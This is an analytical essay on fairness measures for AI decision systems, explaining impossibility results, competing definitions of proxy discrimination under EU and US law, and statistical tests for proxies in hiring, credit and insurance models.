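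In a group where *p* is 0.5, 1 − *x* = *y*, and in a group where *p* is 0.2, 1 − *x* = 4*y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which is perfect prediction.

Suppose instead that the tool gives 60 people in group A and 20 in group B a score of 0.8, and everyone else 0.05. If both scores are calibrated, they imply exactly 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. But the average score among qualified people is 0.77 in group A and only 0.65 in group B.

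*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends these results to three broader conditions: equal score distributions overall, equal distributions among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same in both groups. When the groups have different shares of positive outcomes, an informative but imperfect score can meet at most one of these conditions. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common measures and found 12 combinations, each of at most three measures, to which no other could be added.

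In their main theorem, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a system can satisfy any finite checklist of bias measures and still violate another, even if the groups have equal shares of positive outcomes. However, the theorem counts every difference in the data, including harmless ones, so violating a further measure need not mean discrimination. They also show that well-chosen additions to the checklist reduce the largest violation that can remain.

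### When the conflict disappears

If the groups have equal shares of qualified people, the mathematical obstacle disappears, but a provider could still build an unfair tool, such as one that misses more qualified people in group B.

Perfect prediction also removes the conflict, but under Chouldechova's formula the tool only has to avoid false positives. If it selected the same 40 and 16 qualified people and nobody else, both groups would have 100% precision, a false positive rate of zero and a true positive rate of 80%. The tool would still miss a fifth of the qualified people, and the impact ratio would be 0.40.

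In practice, providers accept small differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models equalise precision and both error rates to within a small margin, even when the groups' shares of positive outcomes differ moderately. They confirmed this on five real datasets. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 datasets that reached a similar conclusion.

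In the hiring example, suppose a better tool selects 40 qualified and 3 unqualified people from group A, and 16 qualified and 2 unqualified from group B. The true positive rates are both 80%, the false positive rates are 6% and 2.5%, and precision is 93% and 89%. Every gap is below five points, but the selection rates are 43% and 18%. In this case the tolerance resolves the dispute over errors, but not the dispute over how many places each group gets.

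Kleinberg and colleagues proved that groups can come close to equality on all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of positive outcomes. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' result, because a tolerance of five points allows much larger differences between groups than a tolerance close to zero.

Two other ways around the conflict change the problem. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates across groups, though the precision of those decisions would still differ. The 2026 paper itself shows that equal precision and equal error rates can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. A provider cannot rely on the second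 result, since applicants to the CV tool may not know its rule or be able to afford the training it rewards.

### How a standard can guide the choice

A standard could start with the harm that each error causes. When a school uses a system to offer tutoring, the main harm is missing a pupil who needs help, so Bell and colleagues recommend comparing false negative rates. When a positive result leads to a penalty, false positives deserve more weight. Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap into harm if high-risk defendants receive a longer sentence:

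difference in average sentence = (long sentence − short sentence) × difference in FPR

This measure compares the share of people in each group who receive the long sentence, counting only those who would not have reoffended. If the long sentence adds 12 months and the shares differ by 20 percentage points, these people serve an average of 2.4 months more in the worse-treated group than in the other.

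The standard must also specify whose harm counts. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Those estimates may help a court set its cut-off, but they don't justify making a defendant's group bear more of the wrongful labels.

The reliability of the recorded outcome matters as much, because error rates, precision and calibration depend on it, though selection rates do not. Suppose 40 people in group B are qualified, but biased managers recorded only 20 of them as such. The tool selects 16 of those 20 and, as before, 10% of everyone else, including two of the 20 qualified people the managers overlooked. Its true positive rate for group B is 80% according to the managers' records, but its actual rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%. The tool would appear to treat the groups equally on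 this test because it had learned the managers' prejudice.

TR 24027 gives the example of parole, where nobody can observe whether people who stayed in prison would have reoffended. If a provider cannot show that its outcome data are reliable, a standard could require it either to compare selection rates as well or to obtain better data.

The legal test points to different measures at different stages. In a claim of indirect discrimination, selection rates are the natural evidence of a disadvantage. The employer must then justify it, and von Ungern-Sternberg (2022), in *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, divides that assessment into three questions:

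- Does the system predict what it is supposed to predict? Precision, calibration and error rates are relevant here.
- Is there an equally effective but less harmful alternative? The employer would have to compare the tool with others that select equally well.
- Do the benefits outweigh the harm? This includes the harm of the decision, of mistakes, and of associating a whole group with a negative trait.

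None of the measures can rule out direct discrimination. A tool could mark down some women because they are women, favour other women, and still select men and women at equal rates. Correcting a gap between groups can also create a legal risk of direct discrimination. TR 24027 lists separate cut-offs for different groups as a way to equalise error rates, but a lower cut-off for group B treats people in group A worse because of their group.

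### Does any measure match EU discrimination law?

Many lawyers object that no single measure can replace the legal test, because EU discrimination law depends on context. The equality directives set no numerical limit, and a court must decide whom to compare, how serious the disadvantage is and whether the employer's reasons are good enough. Meding adds that fundamental rights are neither absolute nor quantifiable, and that courts must weigh them case by case. TR 24027 itself states that fairness and fairness metrics do not correspond one to one.

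One reply is that the law contains more guidance on method than the objection suggests. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that the duty to justify a disadvantage implies standards for how companies make predictions, and that lawyers and computer scientists now need to develop them. She regards the distribution of errors between groups as a normative choice, which regulators could settle with legal rules.

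Another reply is to design a measure around the case law, as Meding credits Sandra Wachter and colleagues with doing in 2021. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of those rejected, within sets of similar people such as applicants for the same job. They offered it as evidence for courts to weigh.

The result depends on what counts as similar. The CV tool treats women and men with a career break alike, and does the same for those without one. A provider that compared women and men only within each of these groups would find no disparity, although a court would have to examine the penalty for career breaks. A standard that allows such comparisons should therefore require the provider to justify each characteristic it holds constant and to report the overall gap between women and men.

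The objection is convincing against a standard that defines discrimination by one number, but much weaker against one that uses several numbers as evidence, because a provider has to decide whether to release a system long before a court reviews it. A standard could set a default measure for each use and allow departures for stated reasons. For CV screening, the default could be the true positive rate where the provider has sound outcome data.

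It should also require providers to report the other measures alongside the chosen one. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a company picks whichever measure makes its system look fair, and TS 12791 suggests using a suite of metrics to avoid gaming. In the hiring example, a provider that had to publish all the measures could still defend its equal error rates, but it would also have to explain the impact ratio of 0.53.

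## What counts as proxy discrimination

A bias measure gives the size of a difference between groups but not its cause. The CV tool might pass 35% of women and 45% of men because it penalises career breaks, because it recognises women's first names, or because fewer of the women hold a required certificate. Whether any of these is proxy discrimination depends on the definition.

Lawyers, computer scientists and actuaries have defined proxy discrimination in at least four ways, based on correlation, prediction, causation and pricing. A system can pass under one definition and fail under another, so a standard that requires providers to look for proxy discrimination has to specify which definition applies.

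### Proxies in the current standards

ISO/IEC TR 24027 gives examples of proxies but does not define the term. A title such as Mr or Ms can reveal gender, musical taste can reveal age, and a postcode or university can reveal race. Removing gender, ethnicity and age from CVs may therefore leave the bias in place. The document suggests asking why a proxy exists and whether the system could serve its purpose without it.

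Under ISO/IEC TS 12791, an organisation that has identified a risk of unwanted bias "shall consider" the "presence of proxies for demographic categories" when it chooses features. It must also consider at-risk groups whose members the data do not identify, which "can uncover proxy bias". The specification defines neither "proxies" nor "proxy bias", and its suggested techniques imply different meanings. One technique makes a model follow known causal relationships, so the model could still use postcodes where they actually affect the outcome. Another, adversarial training, adjusts a model until a second model can no longer infer people's groups from its predictions. A model trained this way could not use postcodes if doing so made its predictions reveal the group.

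Both documents also use "proxy" for a label that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe directly, such as an arrest for a crime. Such a label can cause bias, but it substitutes for an outcome, not a group of people. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, uses the word even more broadly, describing pixel values in image recognition as proxies for shapes, which are proxies for a cat. Every prediction relies on proxies in that sense, so no standard could sensibly forbid them.

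Neither DIN's summary of prEN 18283 nor Napolitano's description of the draft's procedure mentions proxies, but both are too brief to show that the draft omits them. The passage that Davis and Schmidt quote from the Commission's 2023 request does not explain the term.

### Correlation with a protected characteristic

California has adopted the broadest definition. Its Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with one that the state's employment discrimination law protects. The rules set no numerical threshold for "closely correlated". An employer breaks the rules by using a proxy only if it discriminates, and even then may have a defence. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to both the claim and the defence.

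In the interview *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Costanza Nardocci (2024) also starts from correlation, but adds that the link between a feature and a protected characteristic can be indirect, for example when postcodes indicate wealth and wealth differs between ethnic groups. She therefore separates direct from indirect proxy discrimination. These terms are easy to confuse with direct and indirect discrimination in law, which do not depend on the number of links.

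A provider can apply the correlation definition before building anything, by comparing each feature with the group labels. But it needs to know how to measure correlation. For two yes-or-no traits, the usual coefficient is

φ = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)]

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of women and men with the feature, *p* is women's share of applicants, and *q* is the share of all applicants with the feature. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 30 of the women are pregnant. All the pregnant applicants are women, but φ is only 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match) because most of the women are not pregnant. φ is 0.25 for career breaks, which 30% of the women and 10% of the men have had. A standard that set the limit at 0.2 would flag career breaks but not pregnancy. The share of women among people with the feature would be a better guide, at 75% for career breaks and 100% for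 pregnancy.

The correlation definition also covers many features that employers have good reason to use. Years of experience correlate closely with age, and a nursing licence correlates with sex. California's definition can be this broad because its rules include a further test of whether the proxy discriminates. A standard that required providers to remove every correlated feature would leave the CV tool with little to assess.

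Checking features one at a time can still miss proxy discrimination because, as Nardocci points out, several proxies may operate together. Kgomosotho lists typing speed, installed apps and taste in music among the clues a system could use to infer someone's age, income or cultural background. Each clue might correlate only weakly with membership in a group, while all of them together predict it fairly well.

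### Features that help because they reveal the group

The American law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a narrower definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They count a neutral practice as proxy discrimination only if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to whoever adopts it at least partly because it does so. In a predictive model, this means the feature improves predictions because it carries information about group membership.

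A nursing licence is not a proxy for sex in this sense, because it shows who may legally do the job and would do so just as well if equal numbers of men and women held licences. By contrast, suppose a health insurer may not use genetic test results, and its model finds that members of an online support group for hereditary cancer make more claims. Membership is a proxy here because it has no effect on health and helps the model only by indicating who probably carries the gene.

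An insurer can discriminate by proxy without intending to. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a forbidden characteristic predicts the outcome, a model without access to it will tend to find substitutes. If the characteristic predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with something else, such as how far people drive, the insurer can measure that instead. But if the characteristic is itself the cause, as with a gene, more data will only produce better substitutes.

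Kgomosotho also concludes that a list of forbidden inputs works better on people than on algorithms. On this view, a person told to ignore gender understands that the ban covers obvious stand-ins, while an algorithm excludes only the inputs on the list. This probably gives people too much credit, since an employer can deliberately use a stand-in to get around a ban. But Kgomosotho is right that deleting a column from the data does little to stop a model from using stand-ins for it.

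The phrase "at least partly" makes this definition hard to apply. A career break might predict job performance because skills fade, and also because managers underrate mothers. The provider would have to separate the two effects, and cannot do so just by showing that the feature improves the model.

### Effects that pass through a proxy

Computer scientists have tried to separate such effects with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. For the CV tool, one path runs from sex to career breaks and from career breaks to the decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Niki Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that the protected characteristic influences and that should not affect the decision. A decision *R* is free of proxy discrimination through a proxy *P* if

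P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)), for all values p and p′

The term "do" means that someone sets the proxy to a value instead of observing it. The provider could take CVs and add or remove a career break. The CV tool passes half the applicants without a break and nobody with one, so adding a break cuts the pass rate from 50% to zero, and the tool fails the test.

Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for "resolving" variables, which the protected characteristic influences in a way people accept as fair. The classic example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. People who consider the choice of department a fair explanation can treat it as resolving. That judgment can't be settled mathematically, and anyone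 who thinks women faced pressure to avoid certain departments will disagree with it.

This approach is useful in a standard because the provider has to write such judgements down, so a reviewer can dispute a particular arrow or label. But different diagrams can fit the same data equally well, and researchers disagree about what it means for ethnic origin to cause something. For example, a person's postcode may reflect decades of segregation that began before they were born, and a provider could draw that history in several ways.

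### Prices that depend on group information

Insurers have traditionally considered a premium fair if it equals the customer's expected losses, according to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025). They cannot fully apply that principle when losses differ by sex and the law forbids pricing by sex, as EU law has done since December 2012. Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich offered an alternative in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022). *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination.

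Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with features *x* who belongs to group *d*. An insurer that leaves the group out of its model charges

price ignoring the group = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(d | x) is the group's share of customers with those features. The insurer never looks at anyone's sex, but a customer whose features are typical of women pays a price close to women's costs. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) identifies this hidden inference with proxy discrimination. The remedy is to use the same group shares for everyone:

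discrimination-free price = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The most natural choice for P*(d) is the group's share of all customers. The insurer needs to know its customers' sex to calculate a price that does not depend on it, and many organisations lack such protected data.

An insurer might have equal numbers of customers in two postcodes, with women making up 80% of customers in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2. If women cost the insurer 200 a year and men 100, wherever they live, a price based on postcode alone is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180 in postcode 1, and 120 in postcode 2. If the insurer instead weights these costs by the overall shares of women and men, which are half each, the price is 150 in both postcodes. Postcode affected the first set of prices only because it predicts the customer's sex.

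Now suppose cost depends only on postcode, perhaps because of burglaries, and is 180 in postcode 1 and 120 in postcode 2 for both sexes.

| | Cost depends on sex | Cost depends on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a woman in postcode 1 and in postcode 2 | 200 and 200 | 180 and 120 |
| Cost of a man in postcode 1 and in postcode 2 | 100 and 100 | 180 and 120 |
| Price based on postcode alone | 180 and 120 | 180 and 120 |
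| Average price paid by women and by men | 168 and 132 | 168 and 132 |
| Discrimination-free price | 150 and 150 | 180 and 120 |

The prices and the gap of 36 between the sexes are the same in both cases. Under the actuarial and predictive definitions, the insurer commits proxy discrimination only where cost depends on sex. Under the correlation definition, postcode is a proxy in both cases, because the same people live in each postcode. Under the causal definition, the answer depends on whether sex influences where people live and whether the analyst accepts postcode as a fair explanation. The analyst is more likely to accept it when burglaries drive the cost.

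A bias measure that uses only prices, sex and postcodes cannot distinguish the two cases, so the insurer also has to examine costs. Some men also lose from the proxy. Where cost depends on sex, a man in postcode 1 costs 100 to insure but pays 180 because most of his neighbours are women, while a woman in postcode 2 costs 200 and pays 120.

### Limits of the actuarial definition

The result depends on which features the insurer records. If women cost more to insure only because they drive further, cost does not depend on sex once mileage is known. An insurer that records mileage and bases its price on it would then avoid proxy discrimination under this definition, though women would still pay more on average.

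It also depends on the weights. Suppose women in postcode 1 cost 240, everyone else costs 100, and 40% of customers are women in postcode 1, so the average cost is 156. If the insurer weighted the costs for women and men by their shares of the population, it would charge 170 in postcode 1 and 100 in postcode 2, and lose an average of 21 per customer. *A multi-task network approach* allows other weights if they are justified, for example to make total prices equal total costs. Weights of 80% for women and 20% for men would do this, but the insurer would then charge 212 and 100, the same prices as if it ignored sex. A standard that used this definition should therefore fix the weights and let the insurer recover the shortfall in another way, such as adding 21 to every price.

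The most serious limit concerns the outcome data. The same formula applies to the CV tool if the chance of a good performance rating replaces cost. In the earlier training data of 500 women and 500 men, 20% of both women and men with career breaks had good ratings, compared with about 49% of women and 64% of men without breaks. A model that uses only career breaks predicts a 57.5% chance of a good rating for someone without one. Weighting women and men equally lowers that to 56.5% and leaves the 20% for people with a break unchanged.

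By this definition the tool involves almost no proxy discrimination, although it rejects 30% of the women and 10% of the men for their career breaks. That conclusion depends on how accurate the ratings are. If managers marked down everyone who had taken a break, the formula counts their prejudice as a real difference in performance. The definition suits insurance better than hiring, because an insurer's claims are at least amounts it paid rather than a manager's opinion.

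### Pregnancy, part-time work and credit history

Pregnancy is the clearest everyday example of a proxy for sex, but the statistical definitions fit it badly. Suppose a tool gives pregnant applicants lower scores because they will soon be absent. Pregnancy predicts the absence directly, and knowing that the applicant is a woman does not improve the prediction, so pregnancy is arguably not a proxy under the predictive definition. The actuarial formula cannot be calculated because it requires the average absence of pregnant men. The causal definition works better, since sex influences who can become pregnant and pregnancy changes the decision.

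Whether part-time work counts as a proxy for sex depends on how the tool uses it. A tool that counts two half-time years as one year of experience is using hours of practice, which would matter just as much if men and women worked part time at the same rate. If the tool marks part-time staff down further because managers rated them poorly, the provider has to find out why they got those ratings. Managers may have compared their total output with that of full-time colleagues, or may have doubted mothers' commitment. In the second case, part-time work helps the tool because it carries information about sex, which makes it a proxy under the predictive definition too.

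Removing a proxy can also hurt the group it reveals. Suppose recent immigrants are 10% of a lender's applicants but half of those with a short credit history. Among applicants with a short history, 4% of recent immigrants and 8% of others default. A lender that ignores immigration status predicts a 6% default rate for anyone with a short history. Weighting the two default rates by each group's share of all applicants instead gives 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.6%, so every recent immigrant with a short history would face a higher interest rate. Prince and Schwarcz avoid this result because their definition requires harm to the protected group. A standard based on the actuarial formula should add the same condition, or at least require the lender to report who gains and who loses.

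### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

"Proxy" is not a legal category in EU law. A court decides whether using a feature is direct or indirect discrimination, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated the use of proxies as direct discrimination in two situations.

In the first kind, the feature is inseparable from the protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre considered Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate for a job but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her sick pay. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for pregnancy, and that the centre's costs did not justify it. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave a bonus and extra leave to employees who married, at a time when same-sex couples could not. The bank also denied these benefits to unmarried heterosexual staff,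 but the Court still found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation because gay employees had no way to qualify.

The other situation depends on the reason for a practice. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to the residents' ethnic origin. If the reasons were neutral, it could still be indirect discrimination. The claimant, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma, but the Court allowed her to rely on the law because she suffered the same treatment. The man in postcode 1 who pays more because of his neighbours' sex is in a similar position.

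A correlation between a criterion and a protected characteristic is not enough to establish proxy discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court of Justice of the EU held that country of birth is only one of several factors that indicate ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin.

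Whether discrimination is direct or indirect determines which defences are available. An employer accused of indirect discrimination can try to justify using the feature. In *Bilka* (1986), the Court allowed a German department store to try to justify pension rules that disadvantaged part-time staff, most of whom were women. For direct discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin, an employer has only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement, and predictive accuracy is not one of them. EU law does allow some direct age discrimination in employment if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

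Kgomosotho and most other writers treat proxy discrimination as indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some algorithmic bias is direct. Their argument is strong where a model has learned a feature inseparable from a protected characteristic, because the finding of direct discrimination in *Dekker* did not depend on hostility towards women. It is less certain where a model has picked out Roma districts by itself, without anyone knowing. But the Court in *CHEZ* also referred to maintaining a practice, so a provider that discovers that a postcode is predictive only because it reveals ethnic origin, and keeps using it, may have turned a case of indirect discrimination into one of direct discrimination.

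That risk could discourage providers from investigating. Article 10 of the AI Act encourages providers to investigate high-risk systems, but a standard should also require them to document a decision about every proxy they find.

The European Commission has come close to adopting the actuarial definition for insurance. After the Court's 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment ended premiums based on sex, the Commission issued guidelines that still allowed factors correlated with sex if they were "true risk factors in their own right". Its example was engine size, which insurers may use even if men drive more powerful cars. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they cover only sex discrimination in insurance.

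### US law since April 2025

US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, but the Supreme Court has drawn it differently. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Court allowed a company's disability plan to exclude pregnancy, partly because people who are not pregnant include both women and men. Congress overturned that result by statute two years later. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), which concerned a 62-year-old man dismissed shortly before he qualified for a pension, the Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two correlate. The dismissal would have been age discrimination if the employer had used his pension status as a stand-in for his age.

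In the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump set the goal of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then planned to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of that September. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate impact in its rules on credit discrimination. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

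Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue the employer that used the CV tool. State rules such as California's also remain. The change matters more for organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under the statute that covers them, so only the government could enforce those rules.

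The same administration has taken a strict view of deliberate proxies. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting are unlawful if an organisation uses them as substitutes for race or sex. This approach focuses mostly on intent rather than statistical gaps. A university that favoured certain postcodes to admit more Black students would be at risk, but a model that learned to avoid them without anyone's knowledge would attract little federal attention.

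### Choosing a definition for a standard

An international standard has to work under both legal systems, which is a good reason to define a proxy by facts about the data and leave its lawfulness to national law. For prEN 18283, the definition must also be broad enough to satisfy Article 10.

The actuarial definition is too narrow for that purpose. Where burglaries drive costs, an insurer could record that it had found no proxy discrimination and stop there, even though women pay 36 more than men on average. A court hearing an indirect discrimination claim would start from that disadvantage, then consider the evidence about burglaries as part of the insurer's justification.

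Correlation is therefore the better starting point, but it needs limits. A tool with 200 features and ten protected groups has 2,000 feature-group pairs to examine, and many of the correlations will be harmless. The standard could specify how to measure correlation and require an explanation only for features that contribute to a gap between groups outside the provider's tolerance. The provider could then use the actuarial comparison as evidence where its outcome data are reliable, and draw a causal diagram to record why it considers a feature acceptable.

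Features that are inseparable from a protected characteristic need their own rule, because a system can use them without producing a large gap in pass rates between groups. If 30 of 1,000 female applicants are pregnant and the CV tool rejects them all, the pass rate for women falls by at most three percentage points, which is within a five-point tolerance. The standard should treat pregnancy and maternity leave as protected characteristics in themselves, whatever the size of the gap.

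## How to test a system for proxies

The CV tool can still use sex after it is deleted from the data, because many weak clues can together reveal it. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and the tool reads 25 yes-or-no features, each of which 60% of women and 40% of men have. Each feature then has a correlation of only 0.2 with sex, and guessing someone's sex from one feature would be right 60% of the time. If the features are unrelated within each sex, guessing "woman" for everyone who has at least 13 of them would be right 85% of the time. Requiring a majority of 101 such features would raise that to 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly as features are added, but many systems use hundreds of them.

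The tests below check whether any feature, or combination of features, stands in for a protected characteristic. All of them require group labels for at least a sample of people, but their other requirements differ.

| Test | What the tester needs besides group labels | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the characteristic | The features | Whether the data could reveal the group |
| Shuffle or remove a feature | A way to run the system, and recorded outcomes | How far accuracy and the gap depend on the feature |
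| Add the characteristic to a model | The training data, and the means to fit new models | How much of a feature's weight reflects the group |
| Analyse the program | The system's code | Which step inside the system acts as a proxy |
| Causal test | A defensible account of what causes what | How the characteristic affects the decision |

### Predicting the protected characteristic

The provider can run this test before building the system. It trains a separate model to predict each applicant's group from the features, then checks the predictions on applicants not used in training.

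The result is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the accuracy of putting everyone in the largest group. If 4% of applicants are disabled, labelling everyone "not disabled" is right 96% of the time. A model that correctly identifies half of the disabled applicants and 90% of the others is right only 88% of the time, so it seems worse. But 17% of the people it flags as disabled are disabled, more than four times the share among all applicants. When a group is small, the provider should average the accuracy rates of the groups. Here the average is 70%, compared with 50% for labelling everyone "not disabled".

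If the features carry no information about the group, a system that relies on them alone cannot favour one group on average. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a method by Michael Feldman and colleagues that relies on this fact. It uses a second model to predict group membership from the features. However, a low score for those predictions can also mean that the second model was too simple or had too few disabled applicants to learn from.

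A high score shows that the tool could infer the group, but not that it does. Datta and colleagues expect any protected characteristic to be predictable from enough features. The test is therefore useful for deciding which groups need closer study, but it is a poor basis for passing or failing a tool. Predicting the group from the tool's yes-or-no decisions instead of the features only restates the gap in pass rates. If 35% of women and 45% of men pass, guessing "woman" for everyone rejected and "man" for everyone else is right for 65% of women and 45% of men. The average accuracy is 55%, which is 50% plus half the gap.

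### Shuffling or removing a feature

To find out whether the tool uses a feature, the provider can shuffle that feature's values among the applicants, run the tool again, and record the change in both accuracy and the gap between groups. Repeating this with several random shuffles reduces the effect of chance. Removing the feature and retraining the tool takes longer, but shows how the tool would perform without it.

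The simple tool from the example on reweighting passes everyone without a career break and nobody with one. It passes 70% of the women and 90% of the men, and its decisions match 62% of the performance ratings. Shuffling the career-break data gives everyone the same 20% chance of appearing to have had a break, so the gap between women and men falls from 20 points to zero. Accuracy falls from 62% to 50%, no better than chance. Career breaks therefore account for the whole gap, but also for all of the tool's ability to predict performance. A feature would be much harder to defend if removing it closed most of the gap and reduced accuracy by only half a point.

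When two features carry the same information, testing one at a time can miss its effect. If the tool also reads the start and end dates of jobs, shuffling the career-break column may barely change the tool's decisions, and a tool retrained without that column may rely on the dates instead. The provider should shuffle such features together. Even then, shuffling can create impossible people, such as a 23-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the tool's decisions about them may be meaningless.

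Datta and colleagues describe a variation by Philip Adler and colleagues, who obscure any information in the features that could predict the protected characteristic and measure how much accuracy falls. This method detects overlapping proxies if the obscuring algorithms can learn how the features relate to the characteristic.

As with treatments for biased data, a fall in accuracy means little if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased.

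### Adding the characteristic and watching a weight shrink

A provider with the training data can fit two models of the outcome, one without the protected characteristic and one with it. If a suspect feature predicted the outcome only because it stood in for the group, its weight should fall towards zero once the model includes the group. For a yes-or-no feature in a linear model,

weight without group = weight with group + (weight of group × difference in group share)

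The last term is the difference in the group's share between people who have the feature and people who do not.

This test can distinguish between the two insurers in the discussion of pricing, which charged identical prices. Women make up 80% of customers in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2, and average costs are 180 and 120, so postcode has a weight of 60 in a model that leaves out sex. If women cost 100 more than men in both postcodes, adding sex reduces that weight to zero, because the 0.6 difference in the share of women explains the full 60 (100 × 0.6). If burglaries drive the difference in cost, the weight stays at 60.

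Wrong group labels weaken the test. If a random 20% of the labels for sex were wrong, the weight of postcode in the first case would fall only to 44, and the insurer might conclude that postcode mostly measured something real. This matters wherever testers infer race from names and addresses.

Any prejudice in the outcome also affects this test, as it does the actuarial definition. In the CV tool's training data, adding sex to the model reduces the weight of a career break only from 37.5 points to 33.3, possibly because managers marked down both men and women for taking leave. Many modern systems also have no single weight per feature, so the tester can apply the test only to a simpler model of the same data.

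### Searching inside the program

Datta and colleagues look for a step inside the system that is both associated with the protected characteristic and influential on the result. They treat the system as a program and cut it at every possible point, so that each calculation becomes a candidate proxy. For each one they measure

association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

Here X is the result of the calculation, Z is the characteristic, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 1 if X and Z perfectly predict each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when X is replaced with its value for another randomly chosen person. The algorithm flags every calculation that reaches both thresholds, and a person then judges whether its use is acceptable.

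In the version of the CV tool that passes half of the applicants without a break, suppose half of those with a break would also pass if they had not taken one. Swapping the break status of two random applicants changes that status in 32% of cases and changes the decision in half of those cases, so the influence is 16%. To estimate influence to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 18,400 random pairs of applicants.

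Program analysis can detect discrimination that a comparison of approval rates misses. For example, a bank that wants to lend mainly in White districts without being caught might also offer loans in Black districts, but only to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. If it approves equal shares of each group, the approval rates won't show the discrimination, but the analysis will find the step that sorts applicants by district.

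In a test on a public dataset of about 48,000 people, the researchers removed gender and trained a decision tree to predict high incomes, as a bank might when screening borrowers. The tree's first question was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". Their repair algorithm, which replaces parts of a program with constants, reduced the influence of that question by simplifying a later one about education, and left most of the tree unchanged.

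Datta and colleagues also analysed the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US case about exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven. The rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, but the parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. In a Japanese credit dataset, unemployment had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the whole model. They suggest that a lender might justify using unemployment as a business necessity.

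Such small values make the threshold hard to set. Career breaks in the CV tool have an association with sex of only 0.028, and pregnancy, in the earlier example of 30 pregnant women among 2,000 applicants, has an association of 0.014. The researchers chose a measure that requires prediction in both directions so that their method would not flag features that merely contain information about a group. But like the correlation coefficient, this measure makes a rare, perfect proxy look weaker than a common, poor one.

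The method has other limits. The 2017 software handled decision trees, linear models and similar systems, but not large neural networks, and it could miss many small proxies that together have a large effect. The method also assumes a cooperative provider. The researchers proved that no definition based only on how a system maps inputs to outputs can satisfy four natural requirements for proxy use, so their definition depends on how the program is written. Two programs that make identical decisions can therefore get different results, and a dishonest provider could rewrite a program until it passed.

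### Causal tests

A provider can answer some causal questions just by running the tool, as in the earlier test of adding a career break to a CV. Since the provider controls the change, it can be confident that the break caused any difference in the output.

Tracing the effect of sex itself is much harder, because nobody can assign sex at random. Suppose the provider wants to know how much of the gap between 35% and 45% is due to career breaks. It calculates that 45% of women would pass if they took breaks as rarely as men. Breaks would then explain the whole gap, but only if the rest of the women's CVs stayed the same. If many of the women who took breaks would have worked part time instead, and the tool marks down part-time work, the women's pass rate might rise only to 40%.

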